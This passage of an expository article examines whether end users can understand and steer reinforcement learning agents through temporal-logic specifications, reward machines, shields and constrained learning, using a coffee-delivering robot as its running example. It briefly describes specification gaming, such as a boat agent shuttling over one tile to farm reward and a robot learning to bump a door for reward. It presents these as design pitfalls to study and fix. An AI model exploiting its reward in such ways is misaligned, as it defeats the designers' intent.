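# Whether end users can understand and control reinforcement learning agents through formal specifications

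## Learning agents, temporal logic and transducers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the behaviour that earns the most reward. Someone has to write the rule that determines the rewards, and this is hard to get right. Alternatively, people can state the agent's goals and safety rules in a formal language, usually temporal logic (a notation for claims about what happens over time) or a finite-state machine, and software can derive the rewards from them. The idea is not new. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, builds on work that Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove published in 1996.

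Advocates expect formal specifications to help people as well as learning algorithms. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call them more intuitive than traditional reward functions. In their lecture slides, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, Alechina and Logan say one benefit is that an agent's behaviour becomes easier to specify and explain. Both works make these claims about people while focusing on algorithms, and most people who might one day live with a robot have never seen a temporal logic formula.

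### What a reward can and cannot express

Take a household robot that must deliver a cup of coffee and must not enter the bedroom before the person sleeping there is awake. (Coffee errands are a staple of this literature. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still uses one, set in OfficeWorld, a simulated office on a grid.) The standard model of such a robot's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of

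- a set of states, for instance the robot's possible positions, with one initial state;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each step;
- a discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1.

"Markov" means that the probabilities and the reward depend only on the present step, not on how the robot got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For every state, it gives an action or a probability for each action. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards and has to discover them by acting.

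The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward after step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.39 on the tenth step and about 0.14 on the twentieth. Discounting therefore makes the robot prefer to get coffee sooner.

Now suppose that the state records only the robot's position, and the designer wants it to visit the kitchen first and then the hall table. If only reaching the table is rewarded, the robot goes straight there, without coffee. Adding a reward for the kitchen doesn't help much, because the robot can collect it by staying in the kitchen. Whatever rewards the designer chooses, the reward at the table is the same whether or not the robot came through the kitchen, because the state is the same. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a trip to a place and back. The right reward along the way depends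 on which leg the agent is on, but a reward function of this form can't take that into account. The policy is limited in the same way, so halfway down the corridor it has to choose between left and right with the same probabilities on the way out and on the way back.

Alechina and Logan describe a simulation in which an agent steered a boat around a course and earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers wanted the agent to complete laps, but it learned to move back and forth on one tile.

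One remedy is to put the missing fact into the state. If the state includes whether the robot is holding a full cup, the designer can reward it for reaching the table with a full cup. Camacho and colleagues discuss a similar task, opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again, and note that its difficulty depends on how much information the state captures. But the designer would have to foresee the right extra facts for every new task. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) starts from a more general model, in which reward and transitions may depend on the whole history. The Markov decision process is the special case where only the last state matters. Temporal logic offers a compact way to describe which histories deserve a reward.

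### Propositions, labels and traces

Raw histories are poor material for a rule, since they may consist of camera images or joint angles. Temporal logic works with propositions instead, yes-or-no statements about the current situation. The coffee task needs three:

- d: the coffee is delivered;
- b: the robot is in the bedroom;
- w: the person is awake.

A labelling function returns the set of these propositions that are true at each step. Camacho and colleagues compute it from a state, an action and the next state, while *RM-VLM* (2026) uses only the state. Three propositions allow only eight different sets, however many states the robot has. One run of the robot produces a sequence of these sets, called a trace. In the trace {}, {}, {w}, {b, w}, {b, d, w}, nothing is true for two steps, then the person wakes, then the robot enters the bedroom, then the coffee is delivered.

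The labelling function is easy to overlook but important. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) criticise the need to create one by hand for each environment and task. For the coffee robot, no formula settles whether a person who turns over and mumbles is awake, or whether a cup on the hall table counts as delivered, so someone must decide. Suppose that a cup on the hall table does count, as does one at the bedside.

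The length of a step is also a choice. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes one convention in which a new step starts only when some proposition changes, and another in which the labels are read at fixed time intervals. The same rule about "the next step" can mean quite different things under these two conventions.

### The temporal operators

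Linear temporal logic (LTL) dates from a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Its formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives (NOT, AND, OR, IMPLIES) and with operators for time. Five operators matter most here. The formula has to hold at the first set of each trace in the table.

| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
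| X w (next) | The person is awake at the second step | {}, {w}, {w} | {}, {}, {w} |
| G (NOT b) (always) | The robot is never in the bedroom | {}, {w}, {d, w} | {}, {b}, {w} |
| F d (eventually) | The coffee is delivered at some step | {}, {}, {d} | {}, {b}, {w} |
| (NOT b) U w (strong until) | The person wakes at some step, and the robot is out of the bedroom at every step before that | {}, {}, {w}, {b, w} | {}, {}, {}, {} |
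| (NOT b) W w (weak until) | The same, except that the person may never wake, in which case the robot stays out throughout | {}, {}, {}, {} | {}, {b}, {w}, {w} |

People often confuse strong and weak until, but the trace of four empty sets distinguishes them. Strong until requires its second part to become true eventually, as *LeanLTL* (2025) spells out. In the finite-trace logic of *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), weak until is also satisfied if its first part holds until the trace ends.

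Next and strong until are enough to define the other temporal operators. A trace satisfies p U q at position i if q holds at some position j ≥ i and p holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j. F q is shorthand for true U q, G p for NOT F (NOT p), and p W q for (p U q) OR (G p).

Operators can also be nested, which gives the logic much of its power. G (request IMPLIES F response) requires a response at or after every request. Alechina and Logan repair the boat race with four clauses of the form G (up IMPLIES X ((NOT up) U right)). This one means that once the boat has touched the upward arrow, it may not touch it again until it has reached the rightward one, so shuttling over a single tile now breaks the rule. Seeing this from the formula takes some effort, even with the explanation alongside.

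### The coffee formula

The robot's task comes out as

F d AND ((NOT b) W w)

or, in words: the coffee is delivered at some point, and the robot stays out of the bedroom at least until the person is awake.

The trace {}, {}, {w}, {b, w}, {b, d, w} satisfies the formula. The coffee arrives at the fifth step, so F d holds. The person is first awake at the third step, and b is false at the two steps before it, so the second half also holds.

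In the trace {}, {b}, {b, d}, {b, d, w}, the coffee arrives sooner, at the third step. But the robot is in the bedroom at the second step, and the person does not wake until the fourth. The second half of the formula is therefore false, which makes the whole formula false. Delivering the coffee sooner does not make up for entering early, though it might under a numerical reward if the designer had set too low a penalty for entering.

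The formula uses weak until because the person may not wake up. If they sleep through and the robot leaves the cup on the hall table, the robot has done nothing wrong, and the formula holds. With strong until, the same run would fail just because the person didn't wake up.

The formula also allows the robot to drive in after the person has dozed off. It holds for the trace {w}, {}, {b}, {b, d}, where the person is awake only in the first step, because its second half imposes no restriction once w has been true. Keeping the robot out whenever the person is asleep requires a different rule, G (b IMPLIES w). In everyday English, "don't come in before I'm awake" could mean either rule.

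### Infinite traces, finite traces and numbers

LTL describes infinite traces. LTLf has the same syntax but describes finite traces, and Alechina and Logan consider it arguably the better match for reinforcement learning, where training usually proceeds in finite episodes. The coffee formula is in LTLf, so the cup has to arrive before the episode ends.

Some formulas mean something different on a finite trace. Tumova and colleagues use G F kitchen for a robot that must check the kitchen again and again, forever. On a finite trace, the same formula only requires the robot to be in the kitchen at the last step. The last step also has no successor, so X w ("next w") is false there whatever w is. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, which is always true at the last step.

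Specifications can also be simpler when the trace is known to end. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who has to eat her ice cream before it melts if she wants it. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G (wants IMPLIES F eats) is enough. Ordinary LTL, which has infinite traces, needs an extra proposition for "melted" and further clauses requiring that the ice cream start out solid, eventually melt, stay melted, and be eaten before it melts.

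Signal temporal logic (STL) can directly express "within ten minutes" or "at least a metre away", which neither of the previous two logics can. It replaces propositions with thresholds on measured quantities and attaches time intervals to the operators, so that G[0,30] (distance ≥ 1) requires the robot to stay at least a metre from the bedroom door for the first thirty minutes. STL also gives each run a score, called robustness, that measures how comfortably it satisfies a formula. The score is the smallest margin over the interval for an "always" formula and the largest for an "eventually" formula. If the robot's distances over the half hour are 3, 1.4 and 2 metres, the robustness is 0.4. If it had come as close as 0.7 metres, the robustness would be −0.3 and the rule would be broken. Tumova and colleagues note a drawback of this added expressiveness, which is that questions about whether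 a system meets a specification are generally decidable for LTL but generally undecidable for STL.

### Automata and transducers

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state. Its transition function picks the next state from the current state and the incoming label, and some of the states count as accepting. The machine reads a trace one label at a time and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues rely on the fact that every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. (Infinite traces have no finish, so LTL in general needs automata with other rules of acceptance.)

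An automaton for the errand "kitchen, then hall table" needs three states: kitchen not yet visited, kitchen visited, and done. Let k stand for "in the kitchen" and h for "at the hall table". On the trace {h}, {k}, {}, {h}, the automaton stays in the first state at the hall table, moves to the second at the kitchen, remains in that state for the empty step, and reaches the third, accepting state on the return to the table. It rejects the trace {h}, {}, {k} because it ends in the second state.

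A finite-state transducer is built in the same way but emits an output at every step instead of a single verdict at the end. Ronca and De Giacomo attach the output to the machine's current state, while Camacho and colleagues attach it to the state together with the label just read, which makes the transducer a Mealy machine. A Mealy machine with the errand's three states can output 1 on the move into "done" and 0 on every other step, which turns the first trace into 0, 0, 0, 1. The robot was at the hall table twice and received a different number each time, which would be impossible if the reward depended only on its position. Researchers call a transducer a reward machine when its outputs serve as rewards for a learning agent, as they do here.

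### Whose understanding, and whose control

"User" means different people in different works. Krug and Neider's user builds labelling functions. Camacho and colleagues write about a programmer, who selects the propositions and, where necessary, constructs the labelling function. The University of Pennsylvania's project summary *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* gives "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)" as an example of what a user could specify, and anyone who cooks might be able to write that.

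An end user uses or directs an agent without training in logic, programming or machine learning. In the example, this is the person in the bedroom, who knows best how much a robot would bother them at six in the morning. A domain expert knows the task and the equipment. The robot's engineer, for example, can tell whether its sensors can detect that somebody is awake. A formal-methods expert is trained to write specifications and prove things about them. This expert would spot the gap that lets the robot in during a second sleep, but may not know whether it matters to anyone in the house.

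One person can fill two of these roles, but skill in one doesn't guarantee skill in another. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes the research as prompted by a colloquium on robot planning, where a roboticist opened with a short LTL tutorial that contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it. This is only an anecdote, but if engineers make mistakes with the basics, a finding that engineers or logic students cope well with some notation is weak evidence that end users would.

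One question is whether an end user like that person can tell what a specified agent will do. The sleeper would have to foresee, from the formula or a friendlier rendering of it, that the robot may come in after they have woken briefly and dozed off again. The other question is whether an end user can change what the agent does, for example by making it stay out whenever they are asleep. Someone might see the problem but have no means of fixing it, or might find a setting that keeps the robot out and only later learn that it also stopped the coffee.

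## How a formula becomes a goal or a constraint for a learning agent

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from rewards and cannot use a formula directly. Software can convert F d AND ((NOT b) W w) into rewards by turning the formula into an automaton, turning the automaton into a transducer that emits rewards, and adding the transducer's state to the robot's own. An ordinary learning algorithm can then use those rewards to train the robot.

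### The automaton for the coffee errand

To check a run, the automaton has to track whether the coffee has arrived and whether the person has woken. It also needs a state for runs that have already broken the rule, since nothing the robot does later can repair them, which brings the total to five states. The automaton starts in the "nothing yet" state and reads one label per step.

| Current state | Label contains w | Label contains b but not w | Label contains neither |
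|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Both, if d is true as well; otherwise awake only | Violated | Delivered only, if d is true; otherwise nothing yet |
| Delivered only | Both | Violated | Delivered only |
| Awake only | Both, if d is true; otherwise awake only | Both, if d is true; otherwise awake only | Both, if d is true; otherwise awake only |
| Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

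"Delivered only" and "both" are the accepting states, since the person need not wake.

On the trace {}, {}, {w}, {b, w}, {b, d, w}, the automaton stays in "nothing yet" for two steps, moves to "awake only" when the person wakes, stays there while the robot drives into the bedroom, and reaches "both" on delivery. On {}, {b}, {b, d}, {b, d, w}, it enters "violated" at the second step and never leaves. In the automaton, the loophole for a second sleep is a missing transition from "awake only" back to "nothing yet".

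Turning the automaton into a transducer requires deciding how much reward to give and when, which the formula does not specify. In the basic scheme that De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues describe in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, the designer attaches a reward to a formula, and the agent receives it at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula. For example, if the reward is 1 and the robot leaves the cup on the hall table, idles for a step and then enters the bedroom, the trace is {}, {d}, {}, {b} and the robot receives 0, 1, 1, 0.

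In *Lecture 2*, their slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan describe a machine that gives a reward only once, when it enters a terminal state. The reward might be 1 if that state is accepting and minus infinity if it is not. If the designer treats "both" and "violated" as terminal, a robot that has left the cup on the hall table gets no reward until the person wakes. Both machines come from the same formula, but an agent learns different things from them.

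### Learning with the machine's state attached

Suppose the flat has 100 positions. Pairing each position with each of the five automaton states gives 500 extended states. The reward now depends only on the current extended state and what happens next, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again. A robot at the bedroom door is in a different extended state when the automaton is in "nothing yet" than when it is in "awake only", so it can learn to wait in the first case and enter in the second.

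Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, q, a) for every position s, automaton state q and action a. This is the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, q′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new position and automaton state. Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update moves them halfway, γ is 0.95 and the machine gives a single reward of 1, for delivery. The first time the robot sets the cup down in the right place, the estimate for that action rises to 0.5. The next time it takes the step before that one, the estimate for that step rises to half of 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.24. Over many runs, the value of a delivery spreads backwards along the route to the kitchen.

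The robot never reads the formula. As Alechina and Logan point out, it also cannot look ahead in the machine, and it discovers that it has completed a stage only when it happens to do so. After training, it has a table of 500 rows of numbers, or a neural network instead. No part of either corresponds to the words "until the person is awake". The formula determined the rewards, and training on those rewards produced the policy.

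The machine can also be far larger than the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues construct a family of formulas whose length grows with n², while the smallest equivalent reward machine grows with 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants, n = 5 gives a formula of 25 symbols and a machine of about four billion states. This is a worst case, and Camacho and colleagues note that translation tools work well in practice, but a short formula may still produce a machine too large for a person to inspect.

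Knowing the machine also helps the learner. When the robot rolls down the corridor while the machine is in the state "nothing yet", software can work out what the same movement would have earned in each of the other four states and update the estimates for those states too. Camacho and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. They used two grid worlds and a continuous world of moving balls, with thirty runs per method. The method learned much faster than plain Q-learning in all three.

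They also added reward shaping, which gives small extra rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. It helped in both grid worlds but not in the continuous environment, the only one where they used neural networks. In their example of an office robot that must fetch coffee without stepping on decorations, the shaped machine gives the robot a reward of 0.9 for stepping on a decoration. This is harmless because the robot can get no reward afterwards and does better by finishing the errand. But anyone who read the rewards to understand the robot would get the wrong idea.

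### Paying for four conditions instead of one

The basic scheme gives a reward of 0 in both "nothing yet" and "violated", although the formula can still be satisfied in the first case but not in the second. In their 2020 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish these cases using four conditions from runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it runs. A formula is temporarily true if the trace so far satisfies it but some continuation would not, and permanently true if the trace and every continuation satisfy it. It is temporarily false if the trace so far does not satisfy it but some continuation would, and permanently false if neither the trace nor any continuation satisfies it.

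In the coffee errand, the formula is temporarily true in the state "delivered only", since the robot could still violate it by driving into the bedroom. It is permanently true in "both" and permanently false in "violated". It is temporarily false in "nothing yet" and "awake only", because a delivery would still make it true.

A monitoring reward consists of a formula and four numbers, one for each condition. With 1 for temporarily true, −1 for temporarily false, 10 for permanently true and −100 for permanently false, the successful trace earns −1, −1, −1, −1, 10. The blundering robot, which earned 0, 1, 1, 0 under the basic scheme, now earns −1, 1, 1, −100. De Giacomo and colleagues recreate several standard test problems this way. In one, an agent must reach a goal without walking off a cliff, and they use the formula (NOT cliff) U goal with the numbers 0, −1, 1 and −100.

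The labels follow from the existing automaton and need no extra states. An accepting state is permanently true if no path leads from it to a non-accepting state, and similar checks determine whether the other conditions hold.

Someone still has to choose the four numbers, and a careless choice has side effects. In the example above, the reward for "both" is ten times the reward for "delivered only", and the robot moves from one to the other only when the person wakes up. Because the formula doesn't penalize noise, a robot that can bump against the bedroom door would have a reason to learn to do so. Giving the two conditions equal rewards removes that reason.

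When there are several formulas, De Giacomo and colleagues add up their rewards in a single machine and then shrink it as far as possible. In one family of examples with n formulas, this cuts the added states from the order of n! to the order of n, or from millions to about ten when there are ten formulas. They acknowledge that the machine no longer records which formula a reward came from. A person would need that record to tell which rule the robot has just broken, although an algorithm can do without it.

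### A common format, and rules about things the robot cannot see

Reward machines can also be built from languages other than LTLf. Camacho and colleagues propose them as a lingua franca, since any language whose expressions translate into finite automata can be translated further into a reward machine, and the same learning algorithm then works for all of these languages. They list several temporal logics, regular expressions and parts of two programming and specification languages, and say that controlled subsets of natural language would work in principle. The notation an end user writes in can therefore change without any change to the learning algorithm. However, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines can express only finite-horizon properties, which rules out tasks such as "check the kitchen again and again, forever".

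The rule and the robot's own task can also come from different people. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), a manufacturer has built an agent with its own sensors and rewards. An authority then adds a "restraining bolt", named after a device fitted to droids in Star Wars, which imposes LTLf rules about features that the agent doesn't perceive. In the paper's example, a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party knows where the food and the people are. Under the rule, everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, and minors get no alcohol. Applying the rule depends on each person's identity, age and what they have already had, which only the bolt can access.

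The bolt sends the agent extra reward and the stage that each formula has reached. Without knowing the stage, the agent could not behave differently before and after an event it cannot perceive. Neither the bolt nor the agent needs a model of how their features relate, because the agent learns the connection through trial and error.

For the coffee robot, a sensor under the mattress could determine whether w is true. The robot would then need to know only its position and which of the five states is current, so a sleeper who wants privacy would not need a camera pointed at the bed. But the bolt only gives rewards and cannot stop the robot, and the stated aim is that the agent should conform "as much as possible". The authority also has to scale its rewards to the agent's own. De Giacomo and colleagues call the choice of scale an important issue but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

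### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose the manufacturer gives the robot a reward of 10 for a delivery, and the household adds a penalty P for entering the bedroom while the person is asleep. The discount factor is 0.95. The route through the bedroom takes five steps, with the penalty at the third, and the route around it takes twelve.

- Through the bedroom: 10 × 0.95⁴ − P × 0.95² ≈ 8.15 − 0.90P
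- Around it: 10 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 5.69

The two are equal when P is about 2.7. With a penalty of 2, the robot learns to cut through the bedroom every morning, which is the correct behavior for that penalty. With a penalty of 3, it goes around. If somebody then moves a sofa and the detour grows to twenty steps, the detour is worth only 3.8 and the threshold rises to about 4.8. A robot that retrains with a penalty of 3 then goes back to cutting through the bedroom, even though the household's wishes haven't changed.

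A very large penalty can stop the robot from attempting the task at all. Suppose the twelve-step route passes the open bedroom door, and one time in ten the robot drifts over the threshold at the sixth step before carrying on. Once P exceeds about 74, the robot does best by never leaving its charger. A penalty of minus infinity, as in the machine that gives a reward only on completion, makes it stay put if there is any chance of drifting in.

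Sometimes no penalty for entering bad states will make an agent choose the action its user wants. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two actions. The first passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The second has a 0.7 probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, and a 0.3 probability of entering one and staying there forever. Someone who wants the best chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state should choose the second action, because the first always enters one.

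With a discount factor of 0.8, though, an agent stuck forever accumulates a discounted total of five penalties, so the second action incurs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 penalties on average, against one for the first. Raising the penalty only makes the better action look worse. If the chance of slipping is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the average falls to half a penalty, and any penalty above 0.16 gives the right behaviour when the goal is worth 1.

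The solution is to penalize only the first violation. This requires memory, which the coffee automaton has. A transducer can apply a penalty for entering the "violated" state and none for staying there.

Alternatively, the designer can give a reward only if the whole formula holds, instead of scoring the goal and the rule separately. The shortcut then gets no reward, whatever the routes look like. But once a robot has entered the bedroom too soon, nothing it does can change its reward, so the reward gives it no incentive to leave.

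### Cost functions and training losses

A designer who can't choose the right penalty may find it easier to set a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of a second signal, the cost, below a set value. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, derive the cost from an automaton. One function translates each step into a symbol, the automaton reads the symbol and updates its state, and a third component assigns a cost to the new state. One common family of algorithms sets the penalty weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

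An agent that is penalized only when it commits a violation gets no warning. Quint and colleagues therefore use the agent's own runs to estimate how many steps usually pass between each automaton state and the next violation. They add a penalty when the agent moves to a state that violations tend to follow soon, and cancel it when the agent backs away. This would help little with the coffee automaton, which can go from "nothing yet" to "violated" in a single step. It would need intermediate states such as "near the bedroom door". Quint and colleagues used states like this for collisions, with ten levels of proximity.

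They tested the approach on twelve simulated navigation tasks. In nine of them, agents that were given the automaton's state committed fewer violations than agents using the same algorithm without it. In one task where a robot pushes a box, violations fell from 50% to 4% of an unconstrained agent's level, and reward fell from 69% to 55%. The limit was an expected cost of 25, so the agents could still violate the constraint occasionally, which may not be what a user would have intended.

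For robots that learn only from recordings, without trial and error, the formula can be added to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for neural networks trained to continue recorded runs. A version of the automaton that works with probabilities estimates how likely the network's continuations are to satisfy the formula. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the formula's term in the loss against imitation of the recordings.

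In a small grid world with bombs and goals, one type of network, the Decision Transformer, always hit a bomb when the formula's weight in the loss was 0.4 or less. At 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it always avoided the bombs and reached a goal. Another type, the Trajectory Transformer, improved much less. It satisfied "never touch a bomb" in 50% of runs, up from 35%, and "reach a goal and never touch a bomb" in 4.7%, up from 1.8%. The same formula therefore worked every time in one network and rarely in the other. Using a formula also did not remove the need to tune a number, since someone had to choose its weight in the loss.

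### Shields

A shield blocks unsafe actions instead of discouraging them through rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places the shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions at each step, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It works both during and after training. For the coffee robot, a shield removes the step into the bedroom for as long as the automaton is in "nothing yet" or "delivered only", whether a delivery is worth 10 or 10,000.

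Software computes the shield in advance from the rule and a simplified model of what actions lead to. It treats the two as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and finds the situations from which the robot can still avoid a violation forever. Alshiekh and colleagues explain why the shield must look ahead with the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Similarly, a robot that needs two steps to stop must slow down two steps before the bedroom door. The shield interferes only as much as needed to prevent a violation.

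A shield is restricted to safety formulas, meaning those whose every violation is certain after finitely many steps. (NOT b) W w is a safety formula, but F d is not when traces are infinite, because the robot always has more time to deliver. A shield can therefore keep the robot out of the bedroom but cannot make it deliver the coffee.

Planning for the worst case can also give a stricter result than anyone intended. The rule that closes the loophole, G (b IMPLIES w), keeps the robot out of the bedroom whenever the person is asleep. But the person might fall asleep just as the robot enters, which the robot cannot prevent. A shield that allows for this must keep the robot out of the bedroom altogether, so the robot can never bring the coffee to the bedside.

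The model is the hard part, but Quint and colleagues describe a simpler safeguard that doesn't need one. Before each action, software checks whether the action would move the automaton into a violating state and, if so, tries the agent's next-best choice. This is enough to enforce a rule about the actions themselves, such as a ban on jerking left, right, left and right. Enforcing a rule about where the robot ends up requires knowing what the action will do on that floor.

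*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spares the user this work in a family of grid worlds. A single command generates the model from the simulator's description of the environment, and further code computes a shield from the model, which the user never has to look at. However, the intended users are people who write Python training scripts, and a real flat doesn't come with a simulator's description.

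Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the model from data instead. They use earlier runs or a simulator to compute, for each action, a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. They then design the shield for the worst case in each set. The shield also allows some risk of violation. If the household accepts a 1% chance, the robot starts with a risk budget of 0.01, and the shield permits only choices whose worst-case expected budget at the next step is no larger than the current budget.

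They prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for the whole set of models. With more data, the sets shrink and the shield permits more policies. In some of their experiments, shields that relied on single best estimates of the probabilities broke the safety requirement. Methods that adjust a penalty weight during training often do well in practice but can't guarantee safety at any given moment. The robust shield's guarantee holds only if somebody has first collected the data and the labelling function is right about whether the person is awake.

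### What training can and cannot guarantee

A shield enforces the rule, but the robot still has to learn the errand. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms offer a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer specifies how close to the best policy the result must be and with what confidence, and the algorithm calculates how many training steps are enough without knowing the transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "The robot is in the kitchen now and at the next step" meets this condition, but F d and G (NOT b) over infinite traces do not.

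A household robot can illustrate their argument. The robot stands in front of two identical buttons. Each press has a tiny probability p of doing anything. One button can open the way to the kitchen, and the other can lock the robot in a cupboard for good. The robot may press as often as it likes, so the right button is certain to work eventually, while the wrong one never will. To tell them apart, the robot has to see one of these rare events during training. If p is 1 in 10,000, a thousand presses give it less than a 10% chance of seeing one. More presses help, but any number of presses is too few if p is small enough, and the robot doesn't know p.

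Translating the formula into discounted rewards doesn't avoid the problem. Jothimurugan and colleagues compare two actions, which can be pictured as taking the stairs and waiting for a slow lift. The stairs get the robot to the goal at once half the time, but otherwise it falls and never gets there. The lift has a small chance of coming at each step and then takes the robot to the goal. Under "eventually reach the goal", the lift is better because it always comes in the end. But with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 1% chance of the lift at each step, their equations give the stairs a value of 9.5 and the lift about 3.0. A discount factor closer to 1 would give the lift the higher value here, but with a slower lift the stairs would again have the higher value. No single choice of rewards and discount works for every environment.

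A fixed deadline removes both difficulties. If the coffee errand ends after 200 steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 at step 200 when the formula holds and 0 otherwise. Every successful run then gets the same reward, no matter how early the cup arrived. Events too rare to show up in training also don't matter much, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step happens within 200 steps only about 2% of the time.

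The benefit comes from the known deadline, not from traces being finite. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that LTLf goals amount to reaching a target state, and the negative result covers such goals when the number of steps is unbounded.

Littman and colleagues prefer to change the logic. In geometric LTL (GLTL), each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at every step, so "eventually" means "before a deadline that arrives at random". Small errors in the estimated probabilities then cause only limited errors in the result, which makes GLTL much easier to learn from. However, its formulas no longer mean quite what an unsuspecting reader would expect. If "eventually" expires with a probability of 5% per step, the slow lift usually comes too late, so the robot goes back to taking the stairs.

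Other work keeps the formula's meaning and adds assumptions about the environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several that restore PAC guarantees, including a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. For tasks that never end, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal bounds on the number of samples needed when an agent must keep returning to certain states under a constraint. These bounds assume a sampler that can try any action in any state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real flat. The paper leaves more general objectives to future work.

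Another option is to let the agent train indefinitely instead of for a fixed number of steps. In 2021, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* listed as an open problem whether some algorithm could then converge to optimal behaviour for every LTL formula. A 2024 method based on average rewards resolved this in theory. Palasamudram and colleagues have since developed a more direct method and tested it on standard benchmarks.

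Their algorithm works in stages, guessing that the smallest transition probability in the environment is one half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. If the rarest event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the guess is low enough from the tenth stage on. The permitted error shrinks in the same way. Once it is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within the permitted error must be optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. That stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the owner of a robot still in training cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

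## Mistakes people make when reading and writing temporal logic

A learning algorithm trains the robot on whatever formula it receives, and nothing in the training will reveal whether the writer meant something else. Knowing what a single formula means is the narrowest kind of understanding, but the other kinds depend on it.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, in *Little Tricky Logic*, set out to find where people go wrong. They gave participants three tasks: putting an LTL formula into English, as a reader of specifications must; turning an English sentence into a formula, as a writer must; and deciding whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. The questions were short, and most concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. There were four rounds over two years:

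- In spring 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course at a US university answered questions and wrote new ones for each other. The researchers used this round to form hypotheses and give no error rates for it.
- In spring 2021, 57 students on the same course answered 19 questions each.
- In summer 2021, 29 researchers who had all met LTL before answered nine questions each. Most worked at least partly in formal methods.
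- In spring 2022, 11 students from the course answered 19 questions while explaining their reasoning aloud, which helped to separate slips from wrong ideas.

When translating formulas into English, the students got 23% wrong in the second round and 24% in the fourth, while the researchers got 15% wrong. Both groups did much worse at writing formulas, with the students getting 47% wrong in both rounds and the researchers 28%. For traces, the paper gives only the number of errors, which works out to about 12% of answers in the second round, 3% in the third and 14% in the fourth.

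Some wrong formulas came from ambiguous English rather than a misunderstanding of the logic. In the second round, 18 were correct for another sensible reading of the question. For example, if a light "will turn on", some students assumed it was off now. The researchers reworded the questions, and only one such answer appeared in the later rounds.

### A catalogue of errors

Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into eleven categories. The two people who did the sorting agreed almost perfectly in a final test on 28 formulas. Three categories cover missing parentheses, sensible but unintended readings, and answers too muddled to classify. The table restates the other eight for the coffee robot, where d means the coffee is delivered, b means the robot is in the bedroom, and w means the person is awake. The last set of each trace repeats forever, as in the study. The last column gives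 the correct verdict on the formula, and someone making the mistake would expect the opposite.

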